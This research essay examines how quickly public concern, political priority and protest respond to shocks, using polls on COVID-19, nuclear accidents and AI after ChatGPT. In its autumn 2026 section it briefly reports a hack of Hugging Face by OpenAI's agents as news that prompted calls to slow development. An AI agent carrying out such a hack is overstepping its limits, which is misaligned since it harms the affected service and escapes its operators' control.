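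Other studies attribute more of the change to official action. *The interplay of policy, behavior, and socioeconomic conditions in early COVID-19 epidemiology* reports that movement in the state of Georgia fell by 19% in the ten days after social distancing orders, and that the stricter shelter-in-place orders that followed had no lasting extra effect. Pan, Darzi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying human mobility behaviour changes during the COVID-19 outbreak*, followed 100 million devices and found that both government orders and the severity of the local outbreak contributed significantly to the change in movement.

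*The Twitter Social Mobility Index*, which used the locations attached to tweets, found that most states without a statewide stay-at-home order at the start of April had cut travel less than the typical state. Many of those states are rural, which could itself explain the difference. Travel still fell by at least 38% in every state. Most people would probably have stayed home without an order, but it is much less certain that they would have done so without any official signal.

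### Whether people tired of precautions within weeks

Early in the pandemic, the British and Swedish governments assumed that people would soon tire of restrictions. Behavioural scientists objected that the evidence for this was only anecdotal.

Americans' worry lasted beyond the first weeks. The share worried about exposure stayed between 63% and 67% from mid-March to early June, according to Gallup. Strong concern in the Ipsos polls slipped from 66% in early April to 59% in mid-May but remained far above its level of 13–16 March.

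Whether people stuck to a precaution depended on how hard it was to keep up. The share of Americans who had visited friends or relatives in the past week doubled from 19% to 38% between mid-April and mid-May. Meanwhile, the share who always wore a mask when they left home rose from 30% to 51% in five weeks. People may have resumed visits because they were tired of isolation, but some states were also relaxing their rules, and masks may have made visits feel safer.

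The share of people who told Ipsos they had "self-quarantined" dropped from 53% to 43% in one week in April, but it is doubtful that this was another sign of fatigue. That week, Ipsos began to ask separately about "social distancing", which 92% said they were doing. Some people had probably found that the new term better described what they had been doing all along.

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test. It used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone data from 124, and adjusted for how strict the rules were at each point. Five to six months after a country's first compulsory measure, people's avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale, compared with the first month, though it then recovered slightly. Mask wearing rose by 0.73 points over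 the same period and kept rising. People therefore relaxed the harder precautions over months, but not completely. The study cannot show whether tiredness was the cause.

The BMJ's *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19* (2020) reports that around 20% of British people isolated themselves when they had symptoms, and that this share seems to have been low from the start. Work, family duties and lack of savings explained the low share better than flagging motivation.

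Support for the rules weakened sooner than worry did. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* found that American support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020, then held steady until November. In Germany, the University of Freiburg's *Approval for quarantine measures remains high* reports that approval of closing schools and kindergartens dropped from 66% in May to 27% in a later survey. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a Dutch study of 20,475 people, found that support for most measures broadly rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic between late 2020 and early 2022.

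Concern and caution about Covid-19 mostly did not fade within weeks. Eight weeks after the first Ipsos poll, 59% of Americans were still extremely or very concerned, and people were visiting friends and eating out less than at the start.

### What made the response so fast

People believed they could catch the virus. In the survey by Wise and colleagues, the best predictor of whether people kept away from others was how likely they thought they were to be infected. Fear may have mattered more than perceived risk. In the German surveys, fear and worry predicted acceptance of restrictions about three times as strongly as people's estimates of their risk did. These are correlations, and the restrictions may have made people who already accepted them more afraid.

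The counts of Covid-19 cases and deaths also rose every day, which gave people a new reason to keep paying attention. News of a nuclear accident, by contrast, fades unless something else happens. Visits to American businesses fell further where more people had died, which suggests that people followed the local figures.

Almost anyone could take simple precautions immediately, such as cancelling a dinner. Willingness was not enough when a precaution cost more, as staying home from work did for many people. In late March, 57% of Americans worried that they would have to risk exposure because they could not afford to miss work.

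Few technological shocks meet all of these conditions. Americans who feared their local reactor after Fukushima saw no rising death toll in the United States and had no equivalent of staying indoors. Unless they moved house, they could reduce the danger only by persuading a utility or a government to act.

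## How opinion on AI changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release gave people a new tool to try and caused no visible harm. Concern about AI rose afterwards, but apparently more slowly than American opposition to nuclear power did in the first three weeks after each reactor accident. About two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center found almost the same level of concern about AI as a year earlier.

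Pew has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The table combines the results and exact dates in Pew Research Center (2026) with figures from Pew Research Center (2025) on how many people had heard or read "a lot" about AI.

| Interviews | Time since ChatGPT's release | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Had heard a lot about AI |
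|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 12–18 days | 38% | 46% | 15% | 26% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 8 months | 52% | 36% | 10% | 33% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 20 months | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 30 months | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 43 months | 52% | 37% | 9% | |

### When the 14-point rise came

Nearly all the change came in the 32 weeks between the December 2022 and summer 2023 polls. Pew's different wording in 2021 appears to affect only the first row, so it probably did not contribute to the 14-point rise. But it weakens the comparison between 2021 and December 2022, and a small early reaction to ChatGPT could have gone unnoticed.

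Most of the rise therefore happened between two weeks and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and Pew's data cannot show more precisely when. At a steady rate, concern would have risen about 3.5 percentage points in eight weeks. Pew's samples are probably large enough to detect that change, but two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each are not.

Concern may have risen steadily, jumped in May 2023 when AI researchers released their statement on extinction, or peaked before August and already begun to fall. A monthly survey question would have shown which happened, but Our World in Data notes that long-run comparable data on opinions about AI are rare.

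Most of the net change came from the share who were equally concerned and excited, which fell by 10 points. The share who were mainly excited fell by 5.

Concern rose in all groups, and Tech Brew (2025) links the rise to ChatGPT making AI an inescapable topic in the news. The timing fits, and news coverage probably mattered more than personal experience. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of Americans had used ChatGPT in 2023. Most of the 52% who were concerned therefore cannot have tried it.

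Hearing more about AI did not reliably make people more concerned. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points between December 2022 and August 2023, while concern rose by 14 points. Over the next two years, that share rose by another 14 points, but concern fell slightly. Perhaps the early news introduced many people to the idea that AI might be dangerous, and later news mostly repeated it.

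### Why concern then stayed level

Pew's figure stayed between 50% and 52% for three years after the rise. The 2-point increase in 2026 could be chance, since its margin of error was 2.4 points.

AI systems improved greatly over those years. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

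Part of the explanation may be that Pew's question measures which feeling is stronger but not how strong it is. Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and frightened by 2026 would give the same answer both times. A question like this would have missed much of the American reaction to Fukushima, which showed mainly in how strongly people opposed new nuclear plants.

Quinnipiac found a larger change in opinion than Pew did. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Pew's measure rose 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026.

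Quinnipiac asks people whether AI will do more good or more harm, so those who would tell Pew they are "equally concerned and excited" have to choose one or give no opinion. Some of them may have moved from expecting more good to expecting more harm without leaving Pew's middle group. But the two questions also measure different things, since Pew asks about feelings and Quinnipiac asks about consequences. The gap between the two trends shows that some views of AI worsened after 2023, but it does not show that concerned people became more concerned.

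Direct evidence of how strongly people felt about AI comes from only one point in time. In an Ipsos survey of 9–13 October 2026, described by Roser, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Strong feelings were mostly negative, but there is no earlier result to show whether they had grown.

Overall concern about AI also held steady partly because opinion in different groups moved in opposite directions. In 2023, the share of people who were mainly concerned was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but by 2025 that gap had closed.

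Growing use might also have held concern down. By February 2026, 44% of Americans used ChatGPT. Pew had changed its question by then, which may account for some of the increase since 2023. Many users find chatbots helpful. Thirty percent of all adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. People who have not used AI are also more pessimistic. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 6–9 March 2026, 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults (YouGov, 2026).

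That pattern does not prove that using AI reassures people, because those who dislike it may avoid it. The theory also fits young adults poorly. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 are the most likely to expect harm from AI.

### What kept changing

Americans became more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share who expected little difference fell from 24% to 18%, and the share who expected more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%.

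Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise when it asked how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years. In May 2026, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% a year earlier and 75% the year before that. Gallup's share was already much higher in 2025, so it had less room to grow. The surveys in each trend are too far apart in time to show whether any particular event caused the increase.

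The change was especially large among the young. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, according to Gallup. The share rose by nine points among people aged 45 to 59.

Young adults were the least worried age group in 2023. According to Pew data cited by the technology news site OODA Loop, 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI that summer, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern among young adults has continued to rise since then. In February 2026, Pew asked a different question, about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30, 48% expected a negative impact, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of older people.

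Some young people are optimistic about AI, however. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 22% of those under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, compared with 17% of all adults. In May, YouGov (2026) found young adults more likely than older adults both to expect economic gains that benefit everyone and to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. Someone starting a career could reasonably hold both views.

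Distrust of government grew more slowly. The share of Americans with little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026.

Concern in the United States is high by international standards. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Feeling both equally was the most common answer in 15 of the countries. The survey was a single round of interviews, so it cannot show how quickly people outside the United States reacted to ChatGPT, and the American lag may not apply elsewhere.

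### The news of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after reports of the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents, leaders of major AI companies called for slower development. The same month, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic, fearing that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Most Americans heard at least some of the news within weeks, but polls that repeated the same question found no clear change in general attitudes to AI.

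Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for slower development and greater oversight. Some may have exaggerated their interest, but people clearly heard the news quickly, which is the first step in responding to it.

The figures show the second step less clearly. In the same September poll, which had a margin of error of 3 points, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. August's margin was presumably similar, so a rise this small could easily be chance.

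Answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question moved slightly in the other direction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, down from 55% in March. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. The 2-point fall is also small enough to be chance.

The 11-point rise on this question therefore came before the autumn news. Anyone who compared April 2025 with September 2026 would see a 9-point rise and might credit it to September's events.

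A large, rapid change in general attitudes is unlikely, because a shift as large as the one in American views of new nuclear plants after Chernobyl would probably have appeared in both repeated poll questions.

These polls could still have missed a change in what people feared most. Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's present impact on society, and Quinnipiac asked about its impact on daily life, but much of September's news concerned a possible future catastrophe. A person could become more afraid of that without changing either answer.

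Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It gave no earlier result for comparison, so the poll doesn't show how fast that concern grew. When asked to choose, only 33% were more concerned about AI agents harming humanity on their own, while 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do so.

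The Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September is the best candidate for evidence that opinion changed quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that the share who called AI's risks "very serious" ranged from 29% of Republicans to 53% of Democrats. "Rising quickly" may not mean within weeks, because if the earlier poll was taken in the spring, the increase could predate September, as Quinnipiac's did. The Economist/YouGov polls from March and May cannot serve as a baseline because they measured views of AI's overall effects and pace, not of how serious its risks are.

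### Whether more people thought AI was moving too fast

Calls for a slowdown might be expected to change views of AI's pace in particular. Three pollsters asked about it during 2026, with different wording:

| Pollster | Interviews | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | |
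| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | about 25% | 8% | |

These figures do not form a reliable trend. Taken together, they show worry rising in spring and falling back by autumn. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and leaving them out raises Pew's share to 63/(63 + 19 + 2), or 75%. The figures then show a steady decline, from 75% to 71% to about 66%. AP-NORC also asked specifically about AI technology in the United States, which could have affected the answers.

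*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points. It gives no earlier result for comparison. The poll confirms that most Americans wanted slower development soon after the company leaders did, but it does not show that the leaders persuaded anyone.

In Pew's February poll, seven months before the September calls, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The calls may have had little visible effect on opinion partly because many Americans already held this view.

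Other September polls asked what people wanted companies to do. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

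Support for rules was higher still, with 86% in Quinnipiac's poll favouring making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Another shock could therefore do little to increase support, but it could make supporters care more about the issue.

Later polls do not yet show conclusively how opinion responded. The Ipsos survey of 9–13 October provides a useful baseline for strong feelings, but it does not measure change since August. Pew last measured concern in June, before the September news.

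Surveying the same people again could detect smaller changes in opinion than surveying separate samples, because it removes the chance differences between groups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March. Both rounds came before September, so if the centre asks the same people its AI questions again, it could show how many changed their minds after the autumn news. A round held several months later would still leave it unclear how quickly they did so.

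## Why widespread concern often fails to become a political priority

In Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of Americans' fears, AI harming the political process ranked third, just behind another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). When Gallup asked Americans that April to name the country's most important problem, 1% mentioned the advance of computers and technology.

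Both results can be right. Chapman measures how much each thing frightens people, and a person can be very frightened of twenty things at once. Gallup's question makes problems compete with one another, and an election does the same because a voter has only one vote in each race.

A majority opinion can lose to a minority opinion if more people base their vote on the minority one. Suppose 640 of 1,000 voters want slower AI development and 360 do not, but only 1% of the majority would switch candidates over the issue, compared with 5% of the minority. A candidate would then lose 18 votes by supporting a slowdown and about 6 by opposing it.

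Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates on an issue before it can guide their choice. In September 2026, about 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, according to the Associated Press. Most of them therefore had little reason to choose a party because of AI, however strongly they felt about it.

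### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of why public attention fades comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). It has five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed it.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
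3. People realize that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices, some of them from those who benefit from the present arrangements.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and often another issue is just entering its second stage.
5. The issue gets little attention apart from brief revivals, though the agencies and programmes that governments created earlier often continue.

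Downs thought only some problems were likely to follow this path, namely those that hurt only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are not exciting enough to hold attention by themselves. AI seems to meet the first two conditions so far, whereas Covid-19 did not meet the first.

American attention to gun policy in 2022 partly fits the cycle. Shortly after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May, 55% of voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. By October that share had fallen by 17 points. But Congress had passed a gun violence law in June, so some voters may have lost interest because the government had acted rather than because they had realized what a solution would require.

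Environmental concern, Downs's main example, proved more durable than the cycle suggests. Dunlap (1991), in *Trends in Public Opinion Toward Environmental Issues*, found that it declined somewhat in the 1970s but rose through the 1980s to new highs by 1990. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Hilgartner and Bosk objected that problems do not pass through stages in a fixed order and can be in several at once. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), argued that a burst of attention can leave behind institutions that shape policy for decades. If so, even a short burst may have a lasting effect, provided that someone uses it to change the rules.

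The cycle is also of limited help in estimating response lags, because Downs gave no fixed length for any stage. It does not describe AI well either, because in its second stage people become alarmed and start paying attention at the same time. Most Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, but three years later hardly any called it the country's main problem.

### Competition for a limited agenda

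Hilgartner and Bosk argued that problems compete for limited space. A newspaper has only so many pages, an official has only so many hours, and people can follow only so many issues.

In each of the first seven months of 2026, people answering Gallup's question named about 1.3 to 1.4 problems each on average, so all the answers added up to between 133% and 140%. If one issue gains 20 points, the others almost have to lose about as much combined. This limit partly reflects the interview format, since few people would list ten problems for a stranger on the phone.

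In the first months of Covid-19, concern about the virus displaced some concern about government, but not concern about the economy. Between March and April 2020, the share of Americans who named the virus rose from 13% to 45%. Mentions of the government and poor leadership fell from 32% in February to 27% in March and 20% in April, according to UPI (2020). Mentions of the economy and unemployment rose slightly over the same period.

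By early June, only 20% named Covid-19, and nearly as many named race relations after police killed George Floyd in late May. In August, UPI (2020) reported that Covid-19 was back up to 35% and race relations had dropped to 10%.

Such figures cannot prove that one issue's rise caused another's fall. Between March and April 2021, mentions of Covid-19 fell by 5 points, the government by 6 and the economy by 4, while mentions of immigration rose by 6 and race relations by 4. Gallup gave separate explanations for most of these changes. Americans were pleased with the vaccination campaign and more confident about the economy, record numbers of migrants were arriving at the southern border, and the police officer who killed George Floyd was on trial.

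How much issues compete in a poll also depends on how pollsters ask about them. In Gallup's 2022 surveys, voters rated each issue separately, so they could call all of them extremely important. The share who gave gun policy that rating fell by 17 points between June and October, but the share for every other issue showed no statistically significant change.

In 2026, AI's strongest competitor for public attention was the cost of living, which people noticed every time they went shopping. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had been the top issue for four years and became more important than ever in October.

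### How fast attention fades

The simplest model assumes that attention falls by the same percentage in every period:

A(t) = A₀e^(−λt),

where A is attention, t is the time since the peak, A₀ is attention at the peak and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, or the time that attention takes to halve, is ln 2/λ, which is about 0.693/λ.

Interest in a single news story fades within days. *Dynamics of information access on the web* (Dezső, Almaas and colleagues, 2006) found that an article on a Hungarian news site received half of all its visits within 36 hours on average. If visits decayed exponentially with a 36-hour half-life, an article would attract about 4% of its peak hourly visits a week after the peak. The real decline was steep at first and then much more gradual, so the exponential model underestimates how many people still read old articles.

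Public priorities last longer than individual stories. The share of Americans who named immigration as the most important problem fell from 20% in February 2026 to 8% in May. The midpoints of those two Gallup polls are 12.7 weeks apart, so

λ = ln(20/8)/12.7 = 0.072 per week,

and the half-life is 0.693/0.072, or about 9.6 weeks. The table compares the model with all six polls:

| Interviews in 2026 | Named immigration | Model |
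|---|---|---|
| 2–16 February | 20% | 20% |
| 2–18 March | 14% | 15% |
| 1–15 April | 11% | 11% |
| 1–17 May | 8% | 8% |
| 1–15 June | 9% | 6% |
| 1–19 July | 12% | 4% |

The model closely matches the March and April polls, which were not used to calculate λ, but it fails after May. By July the actual share was about three times the model's prediction.

One weakness is that the model makes attention fall towards zero. Immigration is a permanent issue in American politics, and 10% had named it in January, before the February peak. Adding a normal level of attention, B, gives

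A(t) = B + (A₀ − B)e^(−λt).

This version levels off at B, but it still cannot produce a rise like the one between May and July unless something new happens.

The model can fail badly when events keep restarting attention, as they did with Covid-19. The share of people naming the virus fell from 45% to 20% over 7.7 weeks in the spring of 2020, which implies a half-life of 6.6 weeks. At that rate, about 11% would have named it in July 2020 and fewer than 1% in April 2021. Gallup's actual figure for July was 30%, and the figure for April 2021 was 20%. The half-life is also a misleading measure of how quickly people lost interest in Covid-19, because the protests over Floyd's death were drawing attention away from the virus when Gallup took its June poll.

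With half-lives of 6.6 and 9.6 weeks, 43% and 56% of peak attention, respectively, would remain after eight weeks. This suggests that in an eight-week takeoff, fading would probably matter less than how soon attention rose and how high.

### Where AI ranked in 2026

Very few Americans considered AI the country's most important problem from January to July 2026. In Gallup's polls over that period, the share who named the advance of computers and technology never rose above 1%. In July, it was below 0.5% in a sample of 1,200, while 28% named the government and 11% named inflation. These polls came before September's news about AI's dangers, so they don't measure whether that news made AI more important to the public.

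When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, Covid-19 reached 45% within about a month of first appearing in the poll, and terrorism reached 46% a month after the attacks of September 2001. In the two decades before the pandemic, only the economy had clearly exceeded those figures, at 58% in November 2008. Salience can therefore rise enormously within weeks. But in these cases Americans had already died or lost jobs and many more felt they might be next, whereas warnings about AI are mostly about what could happen later.

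Somewhat more people name AI when they can give more answers. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Only 3% mentioned technology, AI or social media, according to *What the public really thinks about AI*, a news analysis from that month. Because the category includes social media, the share who meant AI may have been smaller. In the same poll, 12% named the environment and climate change, and 4% named gun issues (AP-NORC, 2025). The environment never got more than 1% in Gallup's polls in early 2026, so allowing extra answers raises the figures for other minor issues too.

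In a December 2025 survey by the left-leaning pollster Navigator, 7% of voters put AI among their top five issues. That share is higher than AP-NORC's but still low, given that respondents could choose five issues.

Voters named the same priorities when pollsters asked them about specific issues before the November midterm elections. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, followed by the future of democracy at 73% and healthcare at 68%. In Gallup's October survey, reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), the top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. The economy and living costs came well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey described in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before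 U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Polling on war in the Middle East shows how much the type of question matters. Only 3% of Americans named it unprompted in July, but it was among voters' top three issues when Gallup asked about specific issues in October. Events in between may explain some of the difference. Even so, an issue that few people name first can still matter to many voters, so AI's tiny share in Gallup's open question does not mean that hardly anyone would take it into account.

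Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to decide many votes. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November, 6% chose AI and data centres and 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. These are guesses about voters, but they matter because politicians act on what they think voters will punish.

Gallup's categories may also understate AI's political importance. Someone who blames data centres for a high electricity bill would probably say "the cost of living", and someone who lost work to AI would probably say "jobs". Gallup wouldn't count either answer under technology.

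Data centres in particular have become a local issue. In May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In a Morning Consult poll six months earlier, voters supported a ban on building them nearby by only 41% to 37%. Some people who dislike the idea of a local data centre would not ban it, so the two results do not show how far opinion moved.

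By October, 61% of voters told Pew that they disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, and 8% liked them. Kiley and colleagues report that the figures among Republicans were 44% and 14%. Voters who dislike an official's position may still vote for that official. But most voters gave a clear answer when asked about these politicians, which they seldom do when asked about AI in general.

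### Whether warnings of extinction failed to interest people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of human extinction. It found little strong evidence that prominent warnings, including the May 2023 statement on extinction, had increased public interest in regulating AI. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

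The search data are weak evidence for this. Google Trends scales its results so that the highest point in a chart equals 100, rather than giving the number of searches, so a very large spike can make earlier rises look like nothing. People worried about extinction may also have searched for other phrases, such as "is AI dangerous". Searches for "AI regulation" may come from students or lobbyists, and people who want regulation don't need to look it up.

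The timing of the 2025 rise suggests that the suicides drew attention that the earlier warnings had not. But state attorneys general were taking up the issue at around the same time, so some people may have been searching for news about the official response. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative and warn that searches do not necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons for the lack of interest. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

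The response to Covid-19 suggests that the first reason does not hold generally. News about the virus was full of reports of deaths, yet within weeks almost half of Americans called it the country's main problem. Underestimating exponential growth might explain why people were slow to worry in February 2020, but it did not stop them from worrying once cases rose. Concern about AI could follow the same pattern if its harms became visible.

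Personal relevance is the most convincing of the three explanations. It fits both the speed of the Covid-19 response and the strong feelings about local data centres. But it does not fully explain why worry about jobs, which is personal for many people, has not become a political priority. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Yet in July only 1% of Americans named unemployment as the most important problem. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected political action with the risk to their own jobs and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

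AI may have ranked low among people's concerns in large part because they had more pressing problems. This explanation is simpler, and it would hold even if nobody avoided thinking about death. It would also explain why climate change ranked little higher, despite decades of publicity and many campaign groups.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall.

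This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the whole mental health average. The test also didn't require participants to take any action.

In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about as many Americans wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI as wanted it to protect workers. This suggests that the gap between these themes may be small when people do not have to choose. The poll came after company leaders had warned about AI's dangers, so attitudes may have changed since the message test. However, rating an issue as important is weak evidence of who would act on it. A better test would show each person one randomly chosen message and then count how many contacted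 their representative.

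## How quickly protest can be organized

People who consider an issue important still need a time and place to protest, and most want to know that others will be there, so someone has to organize it. A trigger event is one that sets off protest by people who were already discontented or organized, so how large the protest is and how quickly it forms may depend on what those people had in place beforehand.

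Organizers usually start with the people they can already reach through mailing lists, unions or local groups. They choose a target these people share, set a date and publicize both. If enough people turn up, pictures of the crowd can attract others who would have stayed away from a small protest.

Much of the work of organizing a protest is routine. Before a march through London on 5 December 2026, a British campaign group offered a sign-up form, group bus bookings at whatever price people could afford and an evening of placard-making with free food, according to Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*. Miller (2026) directs PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a worldwide pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller reports that turnout has always closely followed the work put into organizing, and blames an unusually small protest in February 2025 on having been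 too busy to prepare it. Organizers may also work harder when they expect more interest, which would explain part of the link.

A shared target lets people with different complaints march together. In February 2026, protesters in London walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI's leaders spoke about the risk of human extinction, while other speakers addressed different effects of AI, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

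### Granovetter's threshold model

Whether people join a protest often depends on how many others have already joined. Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) models this by assigning each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have joined.

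In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts the protest. One protester is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would join a crowd of one, so the protest would end with a single participant.

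Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people are protesting now, F(n) will be protesting at the next step, and the crowd stops growing when F(n) = n. In the first group, F(n) = n + 1 until everyone has joined, while in the second, F(1) = 1, so the crowd stops at one person.

The average threshold is 49.5 in the first group and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small for any opinion poll to detect. Two populations that are almost equally willing to protest can therefore react very differently to the same event, so a small crowd is weak evidence that few people care.

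A small change can also revive the stalled protest. Suppose an accident lowers every threshold in the second group by one, except the one already at 0. The first protester now attracts two more people, those three attract another two, and eventually all 100 join. An organizer could get the same result by persuading one of the two people with threshold 2 to join regardless of how many others do. The protest would then start with two people, so the other person with threshold 2 would join, and everyone else would follow.

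The model is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because nobody can observe thresholds directly. It assumes that people respond to the whole crowd, though many care more about whether their friends are going. It also doesn't specify how long each step takes, which could be a minute in a city square or a week between two marches. The model therefore helps explain why turnout is hard to predict, but not how long a crowd takes to form.

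### Marches after two nuclear accidents

The main anti-nuclear protests after Three Mile Island and Fukushima have firm dates, but their sizes are rough estimates by organizers, police and the press:

| Accident | Protest | Days after accident | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Hanover, 31 March | 3 | 100,000 |
| | San Francisco, early April | about 10 | 25,000 |
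| | Washington, 6 May | 39 | 65,000–125,000 |
| | New York, 23 September | 179 | nearly 200,000 |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | Human chain to Stuttgart, 12 March | 1 | 60,000 |
| | Four German cities, 26 March | 15 | 250,000 (organizers) |
| | Tokyo, 10 April | 30 | 15,000 (organizers) |
| | Tokyo, 19 September | 192 | 60,000 (organizers) |
| | Tokyo, 16 July 2012 | 493 | 75,000 (police) to 170,000 (organizers) |

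The two shortest lags are weak evidence of how quickly people can organize, because both protests had been scheduled before the accidents. Farmers opposed to a planned nuclear waste site at Gorleben had set out for Hanover by tractor three days before the accident in Pennsylvania. In 2011, German campaigners had already planned a human chain from the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant to Stuttgart for what turned out to be the day after the earthquake. The accidents probably enlarged both crowds.

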